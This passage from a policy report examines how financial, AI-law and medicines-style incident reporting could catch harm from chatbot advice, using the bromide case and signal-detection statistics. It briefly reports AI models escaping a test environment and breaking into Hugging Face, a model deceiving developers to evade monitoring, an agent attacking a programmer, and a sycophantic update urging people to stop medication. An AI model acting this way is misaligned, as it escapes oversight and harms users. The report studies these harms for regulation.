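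The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took a similar position in May 2024, stating that investment firms that use AI must still act in their clients' best interests and that their management remains responsible for the AI's decisions. The statement also covers staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' approval. A client can therefore have protection when an adviser passes on a chatbot's recommendation, but not when the client asks the chatbot directly.

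In July 2026, Mills concluded that Britain's overall framework was sound but that chatbots were putting pressure on the boundary of what it covers. About 26 percent of British adults trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. Mills recommended that the FCA complete a review of these tools within three to six months, by January 2027 at the latest. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to carry out that review, leave the Consumer Duty unchanged and publish examples of good and poor practice.

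Britain has also created *targeted support*, which lets authorised firms make recommendations to groups of people with similar characteristics. A pension company could suggest a lower withdrawal rate to customers who are likely to run out of money, without assessing each person's finances in full. The scheme aims to help some of the 91 percent of consumers who don't get traditional regulated advice. Firms told Mills that they can't be as personal as an unregulated chatbot. Their complaint is fair as a point about competition, but the chatbot's lack of consumer protection matters more when its advice is personal, because people have more reason to act on advice that seems to fit them.

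### Chatbots connected to bank accounts

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. The feature works with more than 12,000 institutions, according to Quartz (2026), and shows users their spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and investment performance. ChatGPT can read balances and transactions but can't move money. Anthropic added a similar read-only connection to Claude in November, and Meta's Muse can pay for online purchases by credit card with the user's approval (Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*).

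OpenAI's feature also lets people ask questions based on their "financial data and personal goals" (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI*). ASIC's definition of personal advice has almost the same elements. A general explanation of index funds would still be information, but a recommendation to sell one of the user's funds and buy another would be hard to distinguish from a robo-adviser's. A company could reduce its legal risk by having the chatbot describe options without recommending one, although users may keep asking until it makes a recommendation.

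OpenAI could also use linked accounts to find out what happens after ChatGPT gives advice. It could check whether users who asked about debt went on to pay more overdraft fees, or whether users moved into expensive funds after a model update. It would have to separate the effect of the advice from everything else in people's lives, and users who linked their accounts for help with a budget may not have expected the company to study their bank records this way.

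Payments from banks would give companies a reason to recommend the wrong product. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the state's regulators want to know who is paying when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to make the regulatory boundary even less clear. A referral fee would also undermine a company's claim that it only provides general information, because the company would earn money when a user took up a particular product.

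### Which duties could apply without a client

Many of licensed firms' duties concern the software and could apply to a chatbot company that knows nothing about its users' finances. Other duties require information about the user, which a linked account can partly provide.

| Duty | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot linked to accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Test the advice and record changes | Could apply in full | Could apply in full |
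| Suspend faulty advice | Could apply to a single topic, such as pension transfers | Could apply to a single topic |
| Review a sample of advice | Could apply, but reviewers see only what the user typed | Could apply, with much of the user's finances visible |
| Disclose payments for recommendations | Could apply in full | Could apply in full |
| Report complaints | Could apply if users have a clear way to complain | Could apply if users have a clear way to complain |
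| Ensure suitability | Only by asking for missing facts or declining to name a product | Could largely apply, although some accounts may be missing |
| Monitor outcomes | Mostly through surveys | Could apply to the linked accounts, with users' permission |
| Compensate losses | Difficult, because the user must show what they did and why | Easier, because transactions show what the user did |

Applying every duty to every chatbot would be a mistake because companies might stop their chatbots from discussing investments, just as full device rules could lead companies to stop them from answering health questions. Users would lose much less from the duties to test, record, suspend and disclose. Those duties would also have caught the costly fund in the earlier example, if the tests had compared charges.

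The case for a suitability requirement is much stronger when users link their accounts. A company that asks people to share their balances and goals, then recommends a particular product, has most of the information that a robo-adviser collects and gives users the same reasons to rely on it. An ordinary chatbot could still adopt ASIC's approach to mortgages. Before recommending an investment, it could say that it hasn't considered the user's debts, ask about them, and withhold the recommendation if the answer shows that the user should pay off a credit card first.

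## What must be reported under AI laws, and would it catch harm from advice?

Health and financial regulators mostly leave general-purpose chatbots alone because of how companies describe them. AI laws could close that gap because they can apply to any subject a user asks about. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. But legislators wrote many of these rules for disasters such as cyberattacks and stolen models, and few of them fit the case of someone harmed by following bad advice at home.

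### The EU's monitoring and reporting duties

The EU AI Act places many of its duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that covers certain products and uses. Article 72 requires these providers to monitor their systems after release, following a written plan. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers can supply some of the data, so the maker of a triage tool could ask a clinic what happened to its patients. But the stated aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A provider could plausibly do much of that by testing the system's answers, without finding out whether anyone was hurt.

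Article 73 deals with *serious incidents*. These are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report them to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* depend on the harm:

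| What happened | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of laws protecting individuals | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. The days are counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a software company's deadline could depend on when a clinic using its product found out. An unfinished investigation doesn't justify a delay, because the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

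After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During an investigation, it can't alter the system in a way that might affect later work on the causes without first telling the authority. This rule could matter a great deal for AI advice, because a company can replace a model overnight, leaving investigators nothing to examine.

The definition covers harm from advice because it includes the word "indirectly". Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide with no legal force, gives the example of an AI system whose wrong analysis leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. If the harm still counts when a doctor makes the decision, it probably also counts when a patient does, since the patient is less able to spot the mistake.

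Financial losses are harder to classify as serious harm to property. Taylor Wessing lists the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage among the factors that make such harm serious. A pension that grows too slowly is not damaged property in the ordinary sense, so a provider could reasonably doubt that it has to report the loss.

### Which advisory systems are high-risk?

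A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can be on a list in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people for credit.

Most of the listed uses involve an institution making a decision about someone. With advice, the person makes the decision, so the list misses most advisory systems:

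| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom app that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes | EU product law covers it |
| Robo-adviser | Generally no | The list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice |
| Chatbot that helps tenants contest an eviction | Generally no | The list covers AI that assists courts, not the people who appear before them |
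| Tool intended to influence how people vote | Yes | The list includes it |
| General-purpose chatbot asked about any of these subjects | Generally no | Its provider does not intend it for a listed use |

The reporting duty in the first row is narrower than it appears. For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, so a patient's injury is reported under the device rules instead. A similar limit applies to listed systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. These limits spare companies from reporting the same injury twice, but they also mean that Article 73 adds little in health, where harm from advice is easiest to recognise.

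The last row matters most because of the number of people involved, but as with medical devices, that number doesn't change the company's duties.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing guidance

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of them. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product law. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause on AI regulation.

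Articles 72 and 73 have formally required providers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents since August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone these articles, which are in a different chapter of the Act from the rules it postponed. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The Omnibus also postponed the duty of deployers to tell providers about serious incidents.

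Even in December 2027 the change will be gradual, because systems on the market before the rules apply will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that updates its chatbot every few months may soon lose that exemption if regulators consider the updates significant.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules apply. Under another Omnibus change, a company that builds both the model and the high-risk system will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which then informs the national authority.

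Article 73 also required the Commission to publish, by 2 August 2025, guidance for companies on what to report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, and the consultation ran until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published it.

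Companies need the guidance because the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. Telling someone with a blood clot that they have a strained muscle could count as a misclassification. A chatbot that has always been slightly too reassuring would show no drop in accuracy, and its provider might not find its behaviour unexpected.

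### A separate duty for the largest models

Another part of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having *systemic risk*, regardless of how people use them. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has also published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This duty has applied since August 2025 and is the most promising route for reports about advice from ChatGPT.

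A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
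| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The table seems to cover a user who ends up in hospital because of bad advice, but a company could argue that one person's dietary mistake is not the kind of risk that brought its model under these rules. The Code's safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

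The two best-known tests of the duty so far involved security. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office, and argues that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. If the threshold is uncertain for security incidents, which AI companies are used to investigating, it will be much more uncertain for an injury that they hear about from a newspaper.

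### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, the models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four triggers:

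- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

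The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also limits the term to particular dangers, such as a model giving expert help with making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and these do not include ordinary bad advice.

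New York's RAISE Act originally had its own threshold, which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Legislators later replaced it with California's definition, which Illinois also adopted in SB 315. Companies in New York have 72 hours to report, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four triggers require actual harm. They conclude that even the Hugging Face break-in was arguably not reportable under these laws. When a report is due, it has to include little more than the date and a brief summary. An official who received such a report about bad advice would not learn which model version gave the advice or how many other users saw the same answer.

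### The bromide case under each law

None of these duties applied when the man with bromism went to hospital in 2024. Suppose the same thing happened now to men in Paris, San Francisco and New York, and OpenAI heard about all three from a journalist.

| Law | Would a report be due? | From whom, and to whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, even after the postponed rules apply | Nobody | OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for a high-risk use |
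| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Arguably | OpenAI to the AI Office, within 15 days under the Code | Three weeks in hospital is serious harm, and an indirect link is enough |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | One poisoning without theft, loss of control or deception meets none of the triggers |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | It uses California's triggers |

Under Article 55, whether OpenAI had to report the bromide case would depend largely on causation. OpenAI could say that a link to ChatGPT was only a possibility, but it could also look for the conversation in its own records. If it found that ChatGPT had suggested bromide to a man asking about his diet, it would have trouble denying a reasonable likelihood of a link. Because the duty starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, companies also have an incentive not to look. The Code tries to counter this by having them consider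 sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, where OpenAI would have found the bromide case.

More victims would not necessarily trigger SB 53. If the same answer led 60 Californians to poison themselves in their own kitchens over a year, OpenAI could argue that the poisonings were separate incidents and that they did not involve any of the dangers the law lists.

If the advice had come from a diet app that counted as a medical device, its maker would have had to report the poisoning under the device rules.

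### One event, several definitions

Part of the problem is that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The EU, Californian and New York laws don't define the general term. The definitions Sidhu and colleagues compare differ on whether it covers the bromide poisoning, a near miss in which the user decides not to eat the bromide, and an overly reassuring chatbot that leads thousands of people to delay seeing a doctor.

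| Definition | Poisoning | Near miss | Widespread delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: an alleged harm or near harm event | Yes | Yes | Only if editors can identify an event |
| OECD: an event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm | Yes | No | Possibly |
| AIAAIC Repository: a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes, once published | Only if it becomes public | No, because nothing sudden happens |
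| EU "serious incident" | Yes | No | Unclear |
| California and New York "critical safety incident" | No | No | No |

These differences make it hard to combine the records. A rise in reports to the AI Office could not confirm a rise in the AI Incident Database, because the two would count different things. Sidhu and colleagues are less worried about multiple systems for classifying incidents, since one can record the cause and another the harm. A legal definition, however, determines who must act.

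### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a carefully designed set of criteria would catch the incidents it should. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria, applied in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
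3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation, even without harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale)?
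6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault affecting other systems or countries?

An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

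| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of severe psychological distress | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
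| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated content | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

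The criteria worked best when harm had a clear start and AI's role was easy to identify, as in the espionage case. Only the case about psychological distress resembles everyday advice. No single conversation in that case was serious enough to escalate, and nobody could tell whether a particular user would have become ill without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case by treating the conversations as one group with a shared cause.

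That result is weaker than it looks because it must have relied on the team's own judgement. Criterion 5 requires level 4 harm. When the team applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the distress case nor the Grok images reached level 4 in any single category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these scores together. The team reports that both cases passed criterion 5 once it assessed the harms as a group.

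Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and decided which results were correct. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and that ten incidents can't represent every risk. A better test would give independent assessors a mixture of serious and trivial incidents without telling them which were which. Without such a test, nobody knows how often the criteria would produce false alarms. The study is more persuasive about gaps in the laws, because readers can check those against the legal texts.

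A single case of bromide poisoning would probably end in "discard". It would pass the causation test with limited confidence, but because only one patient was harmed and that patient recovered, the case would be unlikely to reach level 4 or require international coordination.

### Four faults in reporting rules

Gomez and colleagues identified four faults in the design of current rules, and each affects advice in a different way.

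Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights isn't reportable until someone is hurt, even though the developer may never learn what the thieves did with the model. Countries, however, must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Bad advice usually meets only the last condition, because the company sees the answer while the hospital sees the patient. A dangerous answer about bromide should be corrected promptly and recorded as a near miss, but it hardly calls for an emergency alert to governments.

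At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and assessing each image separately would badly understate the harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures at financial firms, requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. The AI Act has no working equivalent, and SB 53 refers to a "single incident". For advice, combining cases would let a company add up dozens of minor injuries from the same faulty answer. But the company would first have to recognise that the same fault led one patient to eat bromide and another to eat something equally dangerous: the chatbot suggests chemical substitutes without asking what they are for.

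**Companies can't test some reporting thresholds.** A developer can't observe "serious harm to a person's health" in its data, because it sees messages and not medical records. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is easier to apply but far too high to catch most harm from advice. DORA instead uses several measures, including whether an incident affects more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, affects at least two EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. A chatbot company could similarly count the users who received a particular wrong answer, but it still wouldn't know how many acted on it.

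A standing condition has no clear beginning, so a rule that gives a company 15 days to report an incident has no date to count from. Gomez and colleagues found the same fault in their own criteria. Psychological harm from chatbots is always spreading across borders, so the criteria would either trigger escalation permanently, until people ignored it, or never trigger it.

They trace all four faults to a lack of definitions and data. A trigger needs a definition of the harm, and that definition is useful only if somebody has data to compare with it. Better-worded triggers alone would not help a regulator that can't see the conversations. The companies that can see them have the least reason to report harm, which is the strongest argument for compulsory reporting.

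### Setting a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies continuously monitor a rate of harm and report when it exceeds a tolerance. Financial firms already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month and investigate when losses rise well above normal. The Bank of England also requires firms to set *impact tolerances*, which define when disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

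The proposal has three steps that must happen in order. Companies first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently count different things. They then measure those categories continuously instead of publishing an occasional study. The last step is to set tolerances, which could cover a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a breach of a fixed limit.

Suppose a company finds that 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, the rate that OpenAI estimated for a week in 2025. Each week, the company checks a new random sample of 1 million users. It expects 700 cases, but the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.9993), or about 26. If the company sets its alarm three standard deviations above the baseline, at about 780 cases, chance alone would set it off less than once a decade.

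How quickly the alarm detects a real change depends on the size of the change and of the sample:

| True rate per 10,000 users | Expected cases in 1 million | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 700 | Less than 1% |
| 7.5 | 750 | About 14% |
| 8.0 | 800 | About 77% |

The company would often miss a rise from 7 to 7.5 cases per 10,000 users in any one week. If it combined ten weekly samples, it would almost certainly notice, because it would expect 7,000 cases at the old rate and 7,500 at the new one, and the alarm would sound at about 7,250. A small company with a sample of 10,000 users would expect 7 cases, and its alarm would sound only at 15, more than double the normal number.

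These calculations assume that cases occur independently and that the company measures them the same way every week. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A frightening news story could upset many users at once, and a new version of the classifier could find more cases even if the users hadn't changed. The company would need to run the old and new classifiers side by side before comparing the counts. It would also need to investigate each alarm, because a rise in distress could reflect a change in who uses the chatbot.

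The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of alarm. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and continuous data, developers will in effect set their own baselines. A company that took its first measurement just after a harmful update would treat the damage as normal. One that reset its baseline every quarter could miss a gradual worsening. If the rate rose by 3 percent a quarter and the company checked a sample of a million users each time, the rate could climb from 7 to 10 per 10,000 in three years, probably without triggering an alarm. Under the original baseline, the 1,000 cases in the last sample would be far above the limit of 780.

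A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline and requiring companies to justify any change to it. The regulator would need enough raw data to check each company's count. Figures from several companies would also help it judge whether one company's baseline was unusually bad.

But even if a company sets its baseline honestly, a high, stable rate would never trigger the alarm. A rate of 700 cases in every sample, for example, meant about 560,000 people a week at ChatGPT's scale in late 2025. Gomez and colleagues say the useful trigger is an abnormal change in harm, not its presence. This makes sense for deciding what needs urgent attention, but it can't show whether the usual level is acceptable. To judge that, a regulator would also need a fixed ceiling, which is closer to how the Bank of England's tolerances work.

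A ceiling on the number of distressed users would be unfair, because many were ill before they used the chatbot, and a company could meet it by turning them away. A ceiling on the percentage of replies to distressed users that are poor would make more sense, because the company can control the quality of its replies. Reviewers could grade a random sample of replies to these users each month. If the percentage of poor replies exceeded the ceiling, the company would have to report and correct the problem, even if the percentage had not changed for years.

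The Commission could include both a change alarm and a ceiling in the template for monitoring plans that it must publish by September 2027. But the template will be voluntary, and Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so OpenAI would not have to use the template for ChatGPT.

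## What could be borrowed from the monitoring of medicines?

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can count the harm, and medicines regulators have done this for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on delusions linked to chatbots, proposes adapting the scheme to AI-related mental health harm. Yellow Card already accepts reports about AI products that are medical devices, so the proposal would mainly add general-purpose chatbots.

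### From a suspicion to a new warning

Suppose a woman breaks out in hives and struggles to breathe after starting a new migraine drug. This may be an *adverse drug reaction*, a harmful and unintended response to a medicine. She, a relative or her doctor can report it to the MHRA by sending a Yellow Card. According to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, they need only suspect that the drug caused it. Americans can report to the FDA through its MedWatch programme.

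Only companies have a legal duty to report. The table draws on the MHRA's *Guidance on pharmacovigilance procedures* for Britain and, for the United States, on *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| Who reports | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and relatives | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Doctors | A professional duty for serious reactions, and for any reaction to a newly monitored drug | Voluntary |
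| The company that holds the licence | All British cases and serious foreign ones; emerging safety issues within 3 working days | Serious and unexpected cases within 15 days; others every quarter for 3 years, then every year |

The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, sets out the professional duty in *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*.

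An American drug company must review information about possible harm from its drugs, whatever the source, including medical journals. If ChatGPT had been a drug, OpenAI would have had 15 days from learning of the bromide case to report it. A company that files a report doesn't thereby admit that its drug caused the harm. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report.

The report on the migraine drug would include the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number and any other medicines the woman took. It would also record whether the hives cleared up when she stopped the drug, and whether they came back if she took it again. Staff would then code the reaction using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that "hives" and "nettle rash" count as the same reaction.

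Each week, the MHRA runs software to find reactions reported unusually often with a particular drug. Staff assess every report about new medicines under additional monitoring, which are marked with a black triangle. For established medicines they rely more on the software, but still check reactions that involve a death or a child. According to the MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions*, a team of scientists and doctors then judges whether the drug probably caused the reaction and weighs the risk against the drug's benefits. The MHRA can add a warning to the leaflet, lower the dose, restrict who may take the drug, or make it prescription-only, and in rare cases it removes the drug from the market.

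Most reports lead to no change. The *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) covers the European Medicines Agency (EMA) database, which received about 1.77 million reports in 2025. The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. Twenty-six of those led to new product information, and the committee was still working on 21 at the end of the year. The 60 did not all come from the 1,201, which concerned only medicines licensed for the whole EU. National regulators supplied 27 of the 60.

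Drug companies found few of these signals through a pilot scheme in which they searched the same database. Between 2018 and 2025 they submitted 61 signal notices, and only one reached the committee. Companies could also raise risks in other ways, so this doesn't show that they found nothing. But the low number is a reason for an AI regulator to collect individual reports instead of relying on companies to announce patterns. The regulator would also need to see the original accounts. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported, and gives the diet drug dexfenfluramine as an example.

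### The proportional reporting ratio

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares how large a share of one product's reports concerns a particular harm with the share for all other products. Suppose a regulator collects complaints about chatbots, and some describe people who stopped taking a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice:

| | Stopping a medicine | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
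| Chatbot A | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Stopping a medicine accounts for 30 ÷ 300 = 0.10 of the reports about chatbot A and 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 of the reports about the others, so the PRR is 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5. The example is realistic, because Dai and colleagues note that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 encouraged some users to stop taking their medication.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20. Chatbot A easily passes, with a chi-squared value of about 57. Another common rule requires at least 3 reports and a 95 percent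 confidence interval entirely above 1. Chatbot A's interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.9.

The MHRA has since replaced the PRR with a method that pulls ratios based on very few reports back towards 1. The PRR is still useful for explaining the idea, and anyone can calculate it by hand.

Passing the thresholds only means the reports deserve a closer look. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Seventy percent were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13 percent were probably due to the patients' underlying illness, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

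A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that chatbot A's users are five times as likely to stop a medicine. Suppose chatbot A has 30 million users and the others have 20 million between them. Chatbot A then has one such report per million users, and the others have two. Chatbot A's rate is half as high, but these reports make up a larger share of its total because its users report other problems less often. The FDA warns that reports like these can't establish how often a side effect occurs or whether the drug caused it. Similarly, the 2026 study *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* treats 185 accounts of mental health harm as early safety signals, and doesn't estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it.

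A signal can also disappear even though the risk has not fallen. If 700 people complained about chatbot A's new voice, only 30 of its 1,000 reports would be about stopping a medicine, and the PRR would fall to 1.5. Medicines regulators call this *masking*, and they reduce it by analysing some products or groups of patients separately.

A fault shared by several products is a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. The PRR assumes that most of the other products don't cause the harm in question. That is reasonable for a database with thousands of different drugs, but a few large chatbots account for much of the advice people get from AI. If all of them were equally likely to tell people to stop their medicines, every PRR would be close to 1.

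### Judging whether the product caused the harm

Regulators look for patterns across many reports, but someone also has to judge whether the drug caused the reaction in individual cases. To do this, doctors often use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions published in 1981. The questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient started again, and whether something else could explain it. Each answer has a score, and the total can range from −4 to 13. The drug is rated a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

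In the bromism case, the link between bromide and the man's illness might score about 8. Doctors had seen the illness before, it began after he started eating bromide, it improved after he stopped, and a blood test confirmed a toxic level. The link between ChatGPT and his decision to eat bromide is much weaker. An assessor would need to know what ChatGPT recommended, whether he had already decided to try bromide, and whether he would have found the idea elsewhere. Without a record of the conversation, it is hard to rate ChatGPT's contribution higher than "possible".

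Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but an investigator can safely submit a saved conversation to the same version of a chatbot a hundred times. If the chatbot recommended bromide in 40 of those runs, the fault would clearly lie with the chatbot. The test would work only if the company had kept the old version, and it would not show whether the man relied on the answer.

### Most side effects go unreported

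Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The median estimate was that 94 percent of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 percent. If the same range applied to chatbot A's 30 reports, they could represent about 170 to 1,500 cases.

Even severe reactions may go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions to drugs. Because reporting rates vary so much, a regulator can't estimate the true total by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed amount.

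### Vioxx

Reports work best for unusual illnesses and badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. By March 2000, its maker, Merck, had results from a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis. Those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected people's hearts. The drug's label did not include the heart findings until April 2002.

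Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial that compared it with a placebo in 2,586 people. In the trial, 46 people taking Vioxx and 26 taking the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other problems caused by blood clots. The withdrawal came more than five years after approval and about four and a half years after a trial first suggested the danger. By then, around 80 million people worldwide had taken the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

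The withdrawal of Vioxx was not unusually slow. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found a median of six years between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.

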